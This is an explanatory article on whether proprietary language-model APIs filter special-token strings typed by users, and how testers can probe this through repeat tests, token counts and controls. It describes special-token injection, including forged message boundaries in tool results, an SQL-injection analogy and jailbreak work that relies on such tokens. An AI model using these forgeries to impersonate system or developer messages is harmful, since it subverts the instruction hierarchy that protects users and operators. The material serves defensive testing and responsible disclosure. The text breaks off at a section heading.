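# Do proprietary language model APIs filter special tokens from user input, and how can one test for it?

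## Special tokens and the path of an API request

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most developers who build on such models have their software send requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answer. The interface for these requests is an API (application programming interface), and it is proprietary if the company keeps the model private.

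A chat request contains a list of messages, each labeled with its author. The model receives a single sequence of numbers, in which a few reserved numbers, called special tokens, mark where one message ends and the next begins. Each special token also has a written name, a short string of ordinary characters that any user can type into a message. If the provider's software converts the typed string into the reserved number, the user can imitate structure that only the provider should write. Providers rarely document how their software handles these strings, so outsiders mostly have to find out by testing.

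### Tokens and special tokens

The numbers stand for tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number, or ID. For example, "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization", according to *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen models. In English, a token averages three or four characters.

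The vocabulary is the full list of tokens, and Qwen's has 151,646 entries. Byte pair encoding, an algorithm that looks for pieces that cover text with as few tokens as possible, produced 151,643 of them. The other three are special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure. They mark the end of a document, the start of a turn in a conversation, and the end of a turn. The model receives each special token as a single number, called its reserved ID. The ID of Qwen's end-of-document token is 151643, the first number free after the ordinary tokens, because the count starts at zero. According to Qwen's *Tokenization*, a technical note on an early model in the family, special tokens should in theory never occur in input text, and their written names exist only for ease of reference.

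A reserved ID gets its meaning from training. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat model sees the ID of its start marker at every genuine message boundary during post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The paper argues that the ID can thus become a learned signal that a new set of instructions has begun.

### One message in two forms

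Suppose a developer wants to ask a model "What is 2 + 2?". The developer's program sends the question in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"role": "user", "content": "What is 2 + 2?"}`

A chat template is the rule that turns a list of such messages into one token stream and adds the special tokens between them. OpenAI (2025) published the template for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, under the name Harmony. In its most basic form, Harmony turns the question into this:

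| Piece of the stream, in order | Kind | Reserved ID |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | special token | 200006 |
| "user" | ordinary text | none |
| Marker between the header and the content | special token | 200008 |
| "What is 2 + 2?" | ordinary text | none |
| Marker that closes a message | special token | 200007 |
| Marker that opens a message | special token | 200006 |
| "assistant" | ordinary text | none |

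The stream deliberately ends with the opening of an assistant message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence, so without that opening it may continue the user's question instead of answering it. The role labels, "user" and "assistant", are ordinary words that become labels only when they come right after a marker, so it matters a great deal who can produce the marker.

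*Chat Templates*, a newsletter article from Asimov's Addendum, shows that a real request under Harmony also includes the date, the model's knowledge cutoff and its reasoning settings, and that the developer's "system" message reaches the model under the label "developer". Templates also vary between models. In a Hugging Face comparison, two chat models that different teams built from the same base model use different markers. Anthropic and several other leading developers do not publish their templates, as Asimov's Addendum complains, so a tester may not know which strings are special for a given model.

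### The stages of a request

Proprietary providers keep their serving software private, but open-source equivalents show the usual order of work. In hungchun0201's *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, a walk through the code of the popular serving program vLLM, the server parses the request, applies the chat template and tokenizes the result before the model runs. NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* describes a similar front end, which also validates the request. A special-token string that a user has typed passes through these stages:

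1. The developer's program sends the JSON message. The string is still plain characters, though the developer's own software may already have removed or altered it.
2. The provider's server checks the input. It can refuse the request, delete the string or change it.
3. The chat template places the message between its markers. Code at this stage can still change the string.
4. The tokenizer converts the characters to IDs. Here the string becomes either one reserved ID or several ordinary ones, unless the tokenizer stops with an error.
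5. The model computes on the IDs. Nothing alters the input any more.
6. The server decodes the output, turning the IDs that the model has generated back into text. It can drop reserved IDs as it does so.

Whether a marker typed by a user can act as a special token depends largely on how the template and the tokenizer fit together. In one design, the template writes the whole conversation as a single text, including the markers, and the tokenizer then converts it all at once. A marker the user typed is then identical to one the template wrote. The other design tokenizes the content of each message separately and joins the pieces with reserved IDs. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes the company's move to the second design. Its first tokenizer treated the markers as ordinary text, at perhaps three tokens each, and users could type them. Later versions insert the IDs directly, so the markers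 have no string form for a user to type.

Output decoding complicates any test from outside, because the reply does not reliably show what the model received. The decoder in *refactor tokenization and update readme*, a 2023 change to Qwen's published code, has an option that drops every token ID at or above that of the end-of-document token. With that option on, a model could repeat a special token correctly and the token would still be missing from the reply the user sees.

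A service can also handle special tokens differently in input and output. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) found that GPT-4's chat seemed to ignore the end-of-text string when a user typed it. When Carlini had the model write the string itself, by asking it to remove the spaces from a spaced-out copy, the reply continued with unrelated text about obesity. Carlini guessed that the server stopped generation only at the end-of-conversation token, so the model began a new document after an end-of-document token.

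### Five treatments of the same string

A service can do one of five things with a special-token string in a user's message.

| Treatment | What the service does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | Returns an error | Nothing |
| Stripping | Deletes the string | The rest of the message |
| Rewriting | Changes the string so that it no longer matches a special token | An altered string |
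| Encoding as text | Leaves the string unchanged but splits it | The full string, as several ordinary tokens |
| Parsing | Converts the string to its reserved ID | The special token itself |

People use "filtering" loosely to mean rejecting a special token's string, stripping it, rewriting it or encoding it as ordinary text. If the string is parsed as a special token, the API has not filtered it. A programmer who asks for help with a file about tokenizers needs the string to arrive intact, and of these four methods only encoding it as text allows that.

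In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of Sourcegraph, which makes a coding assistant, a user called krzysztop complained that the assistant rejected files from a project about language models because they contained special-token strings. A reply said this was a deliberate guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. The struckdown library's *Security* gives a clear example of rewriting input instead of rejecting it. The library inserts an invisible space after a tag's opening angle bracket so that the tag no longer matches, though this protects the library's own tags rather than a model's special tokens.

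Stripping is harder to document from outside. In an August 2024 post, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed that ChatGPT could not repeat the end-of-text string. He thought the service might be deleting the string but did not know. The result would look much the same if the service parsed the string as a special token on input or dropped the token's ID from the output.

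A single tokenizer can offer several of these treatments. Qwen's technical note gives the example of a short line of code that prints the end-of-document marker. The line becomes eight ordinary tokens when the marker is encoded as text, but four tokens, including the reserved ID 151643, when the marker is parsed as a special token. A third setting raises an error. Qwen says that encoding as text is the correct behaviour and used to be the default, but that the team switched to parsing because it was the common, "albeit unsafe", practice among developers.

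### A worked example: the assistant marker in Phi-3

Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, described an even smaller case in a blog post under Karpathy's title. It uses Phi-3-mini, an open-weight model from Microsoft that marks the start of the assistant's turn with `<|assistant|>`.

Willison gave that string to the model's tokenizer twice. With default settings, the tokenizer parsed it as a special token and returned a single ID, 32001. With a setting that makes it split special tokens, the tokenizer encoded the string as text and returned the six IDs 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. Each 29989 is a vertical bar, and 465 and 22137 together make up the word between the bars.

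The two results look identical as text. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a Qwen marker that can likewise be either one reserved ID or six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same characters, so the request and the audit log look the same. Their token counts differ, however. In *How does ChatML do the exact formatting?*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer wrote out five short messages with their markers, ran everything through a tokenizer as plain text and got 129 tokens. OpenAI's API reported 70 for the same conversation. Most of the gap came from the markers, which take up several tokens each as text but only one each as special tokens.

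### The comparison with SQL injection

Karpathy's post compared the problem to SQL injection, which is now the usual description. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A careless website builds a command such as "find the customer called ..." by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. If a visitor types punctuation that closes the name, followed by a second command, the database runs both commands because it receives the website's instructions and the visitor's data as one string.

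Karpathy demonstrated the equivalent with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. Under the default settings, it converted an end-of-text string inside ordinary input to the reserved ID 128001. He warned that user input is untrusted data and guessed that about half of existing code had bugs of this sort. His version of the comparison became more popular, but OpenAI had already made it in March 2023, in its description of ChatML, the template that ChatGPT then used. OpenAI explained that a conversation written as one raw string, including its markers, is open to injection from user input.

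The comparison with SQL injection fits because control and data share one channel. Databases can prevent injection by accepting a command and its values separately, so that a value is never run as a command. Karpathy asks for the same discipline here, with only dedicated code inserting special tokens and no tokenizer ever producing them from a string. This protects a language model less completely, because the model still takes in everything as one sequence. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation markers often fool models even when the tokenizer has split them into ordinary text.

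### Three services, possibly three answers

Users can access the same model family through the provider's own API, the provider's chat app, or another company that hosts an open-weight model. Testing one of these does not show whether the others filter special tokens.

After a customer sends a JSON message to a provider's own API, the provider controls every later stage and shows the customer little of it. Someone who runs an open model locally can print the token IDs, but an API customer mostly gets text back. According to an article republished by O'Reilly, the major providers give only summaries of a model's reasoning, OpenAI supplies no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never supplied token probabilities.

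A chat app adds software before and after the model, which can clean up the user's message, add instructions and reformat the reply for display. Karpathy's and Carlini's observations come from chat apps, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI's API handled the same string at the time.

A third-party host chooses its own serving software, and the model's developer may have no say in how it treats special tokens. According to Zhan and colleagues, vLLM passes a special-token string inside a tool result (text that a program returns to the model) to the model as the reserved ID. With Qwen's published code, two hosts of the same model could easily treat such strings differently. Since the 2023 change, its tokenizer parses special-token strings by default, but the function that assembles a chat still encodes the content of each message as text. A host that uses this function therefore filters the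 string, while a host that writes the conversation out as one text and calls the tokenizer with its default settings does not.

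## Setting up a fair test

Before sending anything, a tester has to choose one service, one model and one message field, and then strings that are likely to be special tokens for that model.

### Choosing candidate strings

Published tokenizers are the best place to start. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), an archived guide to the company's open-source tokenizer, shows which vocabularies older models use. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo share one, and GPT-4o has a newer one. Published code can be incomplete, though. The library gotoken, a version of the tokenizer for the Go programming language, defines seven special tokens for GPT-4's vocabulary. According to a comment in its code, two of them appear in the original tokenizer's README but not in its Python code. Those two open and close a chat message, and are the ones a tester would least want to miss.

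A provider's open-weight models can also supply candidate tokens to test. OpenAI lists seven special tokens for gpt-oss, including one that signals a tool call, and Asimov's Addendum describes the format as very similar to the one OpenAI's closed models use. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, had some success with this approach on Mistral's closed models. They asked the models to repeat strings that related models handle badly because the strings rarely appeared in training. The closed "large" model failed on strings typical of Mistral's "small" and Mixtral models, which suggested a shared tokenizer. It also sometimes replied with special tokens, including the marker for tool calls, and these later appeared in the tokenizer of an open Mistral model.

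Documented formats are a third source of tokens to test. OpenAI documented ChatML only from March to August 2023, according to Asimov's Addendum, but many open-weight models still use variations of it, so its markers are worth trying on almost any model.

Untrained special tokens make poor candidates, because the model has learned nothing about them and its behaviour might not visibly change even if the service parses the string. In the tokenizer of AI21's Jamba model, Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens and only one that was trained. The chat markers that occur in every conversation are a better choice. The markers around tool output are worth testing separately, because a filter may cover the chat markers and miss these. Zhan and colleagues found that a standard option for encoding special tokens as text missed the tool output markers in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations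 from popular open models.

### When the guess may be wrong

A good guess about a model's tokenizer can go out of date. Land and Bartolo used the tokenizer that Anthropic had published for Claude 2 to find strings the model might mishandle. Some of them caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 family. According to Anthropic's *Token counting* documentation page, the same prompt comes to roughly 30 percent more tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 than on earlier models.

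If a candidate string behaves just like ordinary text, the service may be encoding it as text, or the string may never have been special for this model. Unless the tester has other evidence that the string is in the vocabulary, this result does not show that the service filters anything. A reaction to the candidate but not to a similar-looking string is much stronger evidence of special handling. Even then, an error message shows only that the service's filter lists the string, and the filter could include markers from other companies' models.

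*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) used token counts to judge whether two services run related models. It recorded each measurement as informative, uninformative or an error, and never scored missing data as a difference. Half of the 12 pairs in the final test dropped out because of rate limits, account restrictions or missing counts.

A tester can also use Chen's method to check a guessed tokenizer. The tester sends a set of ordinary texts to the API, counts their tokens locally with the guessed tokenizer, and subtracts the local count from the API's count for each text. If the tokenizers match, the difference should always be the same, because it consists only of tokens that the service adds around the text. Chen's score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If 27 of 30 texts differ by 11 tokens, the score is 0.9. A high score is good evidence that the two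 tokenizers split ordinary text in the same way, but it doesn't show that they have the same special tokens, since the texts contain none.

A shared brand name is weaker evidence that two models use the same markers. Chen's score was only 0.54 for two Qwen 3.8 models and 0.43 for two DeepSeek V4 models, so markers taken from one model may be wrong for another in the same family.

### Controls

To find out whether a reaction really comes from a special token, the tester sends the same prompt in several other versions:

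- without the string;
- with a look-alike control, a string of the same shape that is not a special token, such as the word "pebble" between the same brackets and bars;
- with the candidate string broken up by spaces;
- with a plain role label such as "System:" instead of the marker, if the test is about behaviour.

Running the prompt without the candidate string shows how the model behaves without it. A look-alike string shows whether the model is reacting to odd punctuation, and a local tokenizer can help the tester choose one that splits into as many ordinary tokens as the candidate. Adding spaces inside the candidate keeps its letters but stops the tokenizer from matching it as a special token. If the model reacts just as strongly to the spaced version as to the original, the reserved ID is probably not the cause.

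Models use more than special tokens to work out who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that writing style and role tags have similar effects inside a model, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. A model may therefore obey a forged message (text inside one message that imitates the boundary and role label of another) even if the service encodes every marker as text. Without the look-alike and the plain label for comparison, a tester could wrongly conclude that the service had parsed the markers as special tokens.

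All of these controls change the characters as well as the tokens. Zhan and colleagues ran open models themselves, so they could keep the text identical and change only the IDs, a comparison that an API accepting only text does not allow. Splitting the markers added 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, so they also ran a control that left the reserved IDs in place and split ordinary words elsewhere until the token totals matched.

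A tester can create a positive control, a case where the answer is already known, on a local machine. The tester runs an open-weight model with special-token parsing switched on, then off, and applies the planned tests in both settings. Willison's Phi-3 example used a setting of this kind in Hugging Face's software. For llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, IsaacDynamo (2025) added a similar switch in *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint*, with parsing on by default. That endpoint only returns token IDs, so to test the model's replies, the tester also has to feed each list of IDs to the model.

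A test that gives nearly the same result in both local settings will not reveal much about an API. Deng and colleagues split the markers for Qwen3-8B into single characters, saw the probability of the target tool call move only from 100.00% to 99.99%, and concluded that special tokens did not matter. Zhan and colleagues attribute the small change to a measurement that was already near its ceiling. In their own test on the same model, encoding the markers as text lowered the attack's success by 8 percentage points, and by 50 when they suppressed the model's reasoning. A positive control therefore works best with prompts that the model obeys only some of the time, and with reasoning turned off if possible.

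### Where to send the string

Each of these places needs its own test, because different code may handle each one:

- **User messages.** This is the ordinary case and the natural place to begin.
- **System messages.** Developers usually write these, but their software may paste in names or documents from users. Tool descriptions belong here too, since Harmony places them in the developer's message.
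- **Tool results.** These often contain text from strangers, such as web pages. Harmony ranks tool messages below all others when instructions conflict, so a forged system message has the most to gain here.
- **The token-counting endpoint.** An endpoint is an address in the API that does one job, and this one counts a request's tokens without answering it.
- **A raw-text completion endpoint, if the provider has one.** It continues a single text and adds no chat template.

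The three largest providers all offer an endpoint that counts tokens in more than the user's message. OpenAI's takes the same input as a real request, and its total includes the tokens for roles and message boundaries. Anthropic's is free and accepts system prompts and tools, though it rejects a few inputs that the real endpoint accepts. Google's can count either the content alone or a whole request, including system instructions and function declarations, according to *Counting tokens*.

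A counting endpoint may not treat a string exactly as the answering endpoint does. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Token counting* described the count as an estimate that might include tokens Anthropic adds. It is safer to check the count against the usage figure returned with a real reply.

Callers of a raw-text endpoint may be expected to write special tokens themselves, so the endpoint may parse them by design. A test there can confirm that a candidate string is a special token for the model, but it does not show that the chat endpoint parses it too.

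### What each treatment should look like

The table gives the expected result of each treatment in three tests. The repeat test asks the model to repeat a text that contains the string. The count test measures how many tokens the string adds to the API's reported token count. The behaviour test checks whether the model treats the text after the string differently. Results marked with the same letter in the same column can look alike to the tester.

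| Treatment | Repeat test | Count test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | Error | Error | Error |
| Stripping | String missing (A) | No extra tokens | No special effect (C) |
| Rewriting | String altered | Several extra tokens (B) | No special effect (C) |
| Encoding as text | String intact | Several extra tokens (B) | No special effect (C) |
| Parsing | String missing, or the reply breaks off (A) | One extra token | Text after the string acts as a new message |

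The repeat and count tests together can distinguish all five treatments, which no single test can do. The count distinguishes stripping from parsing, and repetition distinguishes rewriting from encoding as text. If the service inserts an invisible character, the tester has to compare the strings by character code, since they look identical on screen.

The table assumes that the candidate is a special token. If it is not, all three columns will show the same results as for a special token that the service encodes as text. "No special effect" means no more effect than the look-alike has. A parsed marker can also have little visible effect, so the behaviour test gives better evidence of parsing than of filtering.

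In the repeat test, the string can be missing from the reply even though the service encoded it as text. This happens if the model writes the reserved ID in its reply and the server drops it. The count test would reveal this, because the string would still add several tokens.

An error counts as rejection only if it is about the candidate string, as in the message krzysztop saw, and the look-alike goes through. Of the 2,160 calls in Chen's final test, 189 failed and 157 succeeded but came back without a token count. Rate limits caused many of the failures, and a tester who sent only the candidate could easily have mistaken a rate-limit error for filtering.

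### Repetition and chance

The tester should keep the model version, host, system message and maximum reply length the same throughout, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 0. Zhan and colleagues explain that replies can still vary because a server processes requests in changing batches, which alters the order of its calculations. They ran each configuration three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run. Token counts can also vary. In Chen's study, one pair of Qwen3 models scored anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0 on the same texts. Sending the candidate and the look-alike in random order helps ensure that any server change affects both.

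A tester would also be wise to choose the decision rule before testing the API. Chen chose a threshold that classified all 12 pairs in a first set correctly. The same threshold then missed two of the four usable related pairs in a second set. A tester can adjust prompts and thresholds on the local model, where the right answer is known, and then keep them unchanged for the API test.

A behaviour test often ends with no reactions. If the string triggers a reaction with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the reaction rate. With 0 reactions in 60 trials, the bound is 5%, so the string could still work once in twenty attempts, often enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 trials without a reaction.

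The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Sixty identical requests at temperature 0 provide little more evidence than one, so the tester should vary the wording.

If some trials produce a reaction, the tester can compare requests in pairs, using the same prompt once with the candidate and once with the look-alike. Only pairs in which exactly one request triggers a reaction help to distinguish the two. If the special token makes no difference, each such pair is equally likely to go either way. Five such pairs would then all go the same way, in either direction, 6.25% of the time, and six would do so about 3.1% of the time. The tester therefore needs at least six such pairs to meet the usual 5% threshold.

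### Rules of conduct

A behaviour test needs only a harmless request, such as asking the model to end its reply with the word "lantern". If the word appears, the tester learns as much about the filter as they would from a dangerous request. A low limit on reply length also prevents a disrupted model from generating a long reply that the tester has to pay for.

Before sending any requests, the tester should read the provider's terms of use and its policy on reporting security flaws, and ask for permission if it is unclear whether the test is allowed. The tester should use their own account and should not evade rate limits or access controls. Chen used ordinary API calls, and removed login credentials and the models' raw replies from the published data.

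A tester who finds that a service parses special tokens should tell the provider and allow time for a repair before publishing. Reporting a problem can lead to a fix. When Land and Bartolo reported that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models was wrongly splitting some special tokens, the Gemma team released one.

Testers should send image or video placeholder strings only to a machine that they control and nobody else is using. These special tokens stand for an attached picture or clip, and on a shared service, one without a matching file can crash a server that is also handling other customers' requests.

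## Asking the model to repeat the string

Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, ran the repeat test with a single short request:

`Repeat the following words once: 'He<special token>llo!'`

The tester replaces the words in angle brackets with a real special token. The token splits an ordinary word so that the tester can check the reply for each half. If both halves come back, the text around the token reached the model, and only what happened to the token is uncertain. If the reply stops after "He", the token probably caused it to stop.

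Zhu and colleagues study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to write content it would normally refuse to. Their method relies on special tokens, so they wanted to know beforehand whether a platform removes them. A platform that does should consistently return "Hello!", while one that passes them on may return something unpredictable.

Zhu and colleagues tried the prompt with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Poe and HuggingChat, two chat services that offer other companies' models. Both gave abnormal replies, and the paper concludes that neither service removes special tokens. It shows one screenshot from each service and doesn't test a look-alike string for comparison. The conclusion is still plausible, since Llama's special tokens are public and a model that received only "Hello!" would very likely repeat it. But the replies don't prove that the services parsed the string as special tokens. The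 services could have encoded it as ordinary text, and a small model could have failed to repeat the unusual punctuation. Zhu and colleagues did not report this test for proprietary APIs, where the input for their attack contains no special tokens.

### What each reply can mean

A reply of "Hello!" without the marker does not prove that the API stripped the marker from the input. The server may have parsed the marker as a special token and then removed that token from the model's output. vLLM removes special tokens from output by default, so a host with no input filter could appear to have one.

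The two-way reading does not cover an exact copy. The obvious explanation for one is that the service encoded the string as text and the model copied ordinary characters, but a service can also parse the string as a special token and leave special tokens visible in its output. For Google's Gemma 4 models, vLLM keeps special tokens in the output when a request includes tools, because the code that detects tool calls relies on them. The same server can therefore hide a special token in one reply and show it in the next, so it is best to leave tools out of a repeat test.

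| Reply | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| "Hello!" | Stripping; parsing, if the server drops the ID from the output; encoding as text, if the model writes the reserved ID in its copy; a model that tidies up the word |
| Exact copy | Encoding as text; parsing, if the server shows special tokens in the output |
| "He" and nothing more | Parsing; encoding as text, if the model's copy ends its own turn |
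| Altered string | Rewriting; a copying mistake |
| Something unrelated | Parsing; a model confused by unfamiliar text |

A model can mistake even an ordinary token for a special one. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a January 2025 post, reports that the rare token "Nameeee" often came back as unusual symbols, emojis or acronyms containing an "M". The reasoning model R1 occasionally read it as a special token, such as the marker that ends its thinking. A tester who saw only that reply might well conclude, wrongly, that the service had parsed a special token in the input.

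### How reliable the test is when the answer is known

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, ran a repeat test on five open-weight models, including Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b, where they controlled how special tokens were handled. Each prompt contained a block of text with a line, such as a log entry, and a short transcript that included the model's own markers. The models had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED".

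The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five models. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting, one that replaces each marker with a placeholder and one that swaps its characters for similar-looking wide versions.

| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
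| Rewriting with a placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Rewriting with wide characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 |
| Encoding as text | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 |

The models copied the string exactly about eleven times as often when the markers were encoded as text as when they were parsed. A failed copy is less informative, because the models also failed in 26% of cases when they received the markers as text. If a tester considers parsing and encoding as text equally likely beforehand, an exact copy raises the probability of encoding as text to about 92%, while a failed copy raises the probability of parsing to only 78%. These figures assume that the model behind an API copies about as well as the average of these five, but a stronger model might fail less often.

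Yang and colleagues attribute the low score under parsing to the model having to produce an ID that ends its turn when it copies the marker. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also rarely produced a correct count or a correctly redacted block, and neither contains a marker. The problem probably starts with the input, where a parsed marker can end the user's message in the middle of the block.

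A few exact copies survived parsing. Some of them may come from Qwen3.8-27B, whose tokenizer does not label six of the eight structural tokens in its chat template as special. A decoder that drops only tokens labeled special would leave those six in the reply. An exact copy of a tool marker is therefore weaker evidence of filtering than one of a marker that opens or closes a chat message.

### Follow-up questions

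The most useful follow-up questions have answers that don't contain the complete marker. The reply then has no special token that the server could drop or that could end the model's turn early.

In one such question, the tester asks the model to write every character between "He" and "llo!", separated by hyphens. If the service stripped the string, the model should find nothing there. If the service encoded it as text, the model should be able to list the brackets, bars and letters. If the service rewrote the string, the list may contain an extra or unusual character, though a model can easily overlook an invisible one.

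Parsing is harder to recognize this way. The model receives a single reserved ID instead of the marker's letters, so it may skip the marker, invent a spelling or give one it learned in training. A full and correct list is therefore good evidence against stripping but not against parsing. In Yang and colleagues' results, models named the first marker correctly 8.8% of the time even after stripping had removed every marker, presumably by guessing from what they knew of their own chat format.

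The tester can make guessing harder by putting two markers in the text in random order, the candidate and a look-alike containing an unpredictable word such as "pebble". The tester then asks the model which marker's word comes first and has it answer without the brackets. A model that gets the order right over many trials must have received some trace of both markers. Asking the model to count the markers works less well. The models in Yang and colleagues' test counted correctly less than half the time even when the markers arrived intact.

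If the answers still fit both parsing and encoding as text, the token count that the API reports can often decide between them.

### When an invented marker disappears too

A 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Special characters causing text loss issues*, describes a user asking GPT-4 to repeat `<|blocked|>`. The model replied that the user had not provided any text. The same thing happened with any word between `<|` and `|>`, unless the user added spaces or punctuation. When the user refreshed the page, the string had also disappeared from the user's own message.

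The word "blocked" was an invented example, and the user had found nothing unusual when running the text through OpenAI's published tokenizer. If no such special token exists, the service cannot have parsed the string as one, and the output decoder had no reserved ID to drop. If the service had encoded the string as ordinary text, the word would have stayed readable. Most likely, the software deleted any text that matched a certain pattern before the model saw it, without checking it against a list of real special tokens.

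The user suspected a filter that used a regular expression, a pattern that matches text by its form. For example, `<\|\w+\|>` matches `<|` and `|>` with any run of letters, digits or underscores between them. A filter using this pattern would delete `<|blocked|>` but keep `<|not blocked|>`, which fits the exception for spaces. The disappearance after a refresh is also consistent with a filter, because it suggests that the service had saved the shortened message.

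One reply in the thread explained that OpenAI prevents user text from turning into the special tokens that separate messages. That is a sensible reason to filter input, but it would not require removing invented words.

If the candidate vanishes and the look-alike control survives, the service treats the two differently, using either a list of strings or parsing. If both vanish but the version with spaces survives, the service probably strips by pattern. A tester who only checked whether the candidate and the look-alike behaved alike would miss this filter. Stripping by pattern can also remove users' harmless text without warning.

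Another early post, *‹|endoftext|› is a vanishing text?*, reports the same behavior for a real special token. ChatGPT treated a prompt that contained only the end-of-text string as empty. When the string was in the middle of a sentence the user wanted corrected, it also disappeared from the displayed message. The post notes that Reddit users had seen strange replies two months earlier, but the text had not vanished. OpenAI may have changed its filter in between, which is a good reason to record the date of every test.

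### Strings that the model writes itself

Carlini's example dates from the same period. GPT-4's chat ignored a typed end-of-text string but changed the subject after writing one itself. A filter on user input would explain the difference. If the service was deleting text between these marks at the time, the model never received the typed string. Carlini also typed a copy with spaces between the characters and asked the model to remove the spaces. That copy would have passed the filter, which would not have checked the model's output.

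Carlini told OpenAI about the behavior on July 18, 2023 and published it on August 3. OpenAI replied that it was not worried about anyone exploiting it. Carlini largely agreed and called it a fun bug, but described a more realistic case in which a chatbot's software inserts a user's data into the prompt. If the data leads the model to write the end-of-text token, the rest of the reply can go wrong.

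A tester can examine output handling separately by asking the model to assemble the candidate string from its parts, then doing the same with a look-alike. The candidate may appear in the reply, be missing from it, cut it short or be followed by unrelated text. None of these results shows how the service treats the same string in a user's message, and a service that passes every input test may still mishandle a special token that its model generates.

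Two bug reports from 2026 show that output handling can still fail on proprietary services. In April, a developer called zaidkaraymeh reported in *gpt-realtime-1.5 leaks audio control tokens* that the OpenAI voice model gpt-realtime-1.5 was mixing audio markers into its text. The markers appeared in the first reply of every session, through both OpenAI's own API and Microsoft's Azure, but never with the earlier gpt-realtime model. Customers who sent the text to another company's speech software heard it read out "audio text caption quality nine" before the greeting.

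Google's developer forum has a similar report, *[BUG] Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio outputs control characters*, about a call on January 9, 2026. The model put control markers in the transcript and produced no sound for at least ten seconds.

The two reports show that a proprietary service does not always hide its markers in the output, and they give testers strings to try on models whose chat templates are secret. Neither report is evidence about input filtering, since no user had typed the markers.

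### Repeat tests on newer models

OpenAI may have replaced the software behind the 2023 observations several times since then. Karpathy's failed attempt to get ChatGPT to repeat the end-of-text string is more recent, but it dates from 2024 and used the chat app rather than the API.

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes what is probably the largest repeat test on a hosted API. Its author removed tokens with nonstandard characters from the 128,000-token vocabulary and asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 in two requests with slightly different formatting. The author called this "dirt cheap", although it took more than 141,000 requests. The test was meant to find tokens that the model handles strangely, so it does not show whether DeepSeek filters special tokens, but the same method would work for that.

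Yang and colleagues tested models released in 2026, but only on their own machines. Neither their test nor the DeepSeek test shows how the current APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google handle a typed special token. Someone with an account could run the repeat test on those APIs in a few minutes. Sending the candidate, the look-alike and the version with spaces twenty times each, with varied wording, takes only sixty short requests per model.

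## Counting the tokens the API reports

A service that parses a special token can give the same reply as one that encodes its string as text, but the model receives a different number of tokens. The assistant marker in Phi-3, for example, is one token when parsed and six when encoded as text. Most APIs report how many tokens a request contained, because they charge by the token. A tester can therefore count the tokens a string adds without relying on the model to copy anything correctly.

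### The formula

The tester writes a message that starts with a separator, followed by m copies of the string with the same separator after each one. The reported total should then be:

N(m) = a + m(c + t)

The fixed overhead, a, covers the tokens that the service adds around the message and anything the tester writes only once. Each separator adds c tokens, and each copy of the string adds t. The value of t is 0 if the service strips the string, 1 if it parses it, and k if it encodes it as text, where k is the number of ordinary tokens in the string. If the service rewrites the string, t is usually close to k and often slightly higher, because an inserted character tends to need its own token. A service that rejects the string returns an error instead of a count.

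Suppose that a = 20, c = 1 and k = 6:

| Treatment | t | Total for 1 copy | Total for 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Parsing | 1 | 22 | 40 |
| Encoding as text | 6 | 27 | 90 |

The tester does not need to know a or c beforehand. A control message with the same separators but no copies of the string uses a + mc tokens, which is 30 for m = 10. Subtracting this from the test message's total and dividing by m gives t. If the test message's total is 90, t is (90 − 30) / 10 = 6. If the service strips the string, the model receives exactly the control message, so the two totals should be identical.

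The figures in *How does ChatML do the exact formatting?* support a similar calculation. The messages came to 61 tokens without their ten markers, so each marker added about 6.8 tokens in the developer's count of 129 and about 0.9 in OpenAI's count of 70. That difference is easy to see, although this was not a test of filtering because the API had added the markers itself.

### Why one copy is not enough

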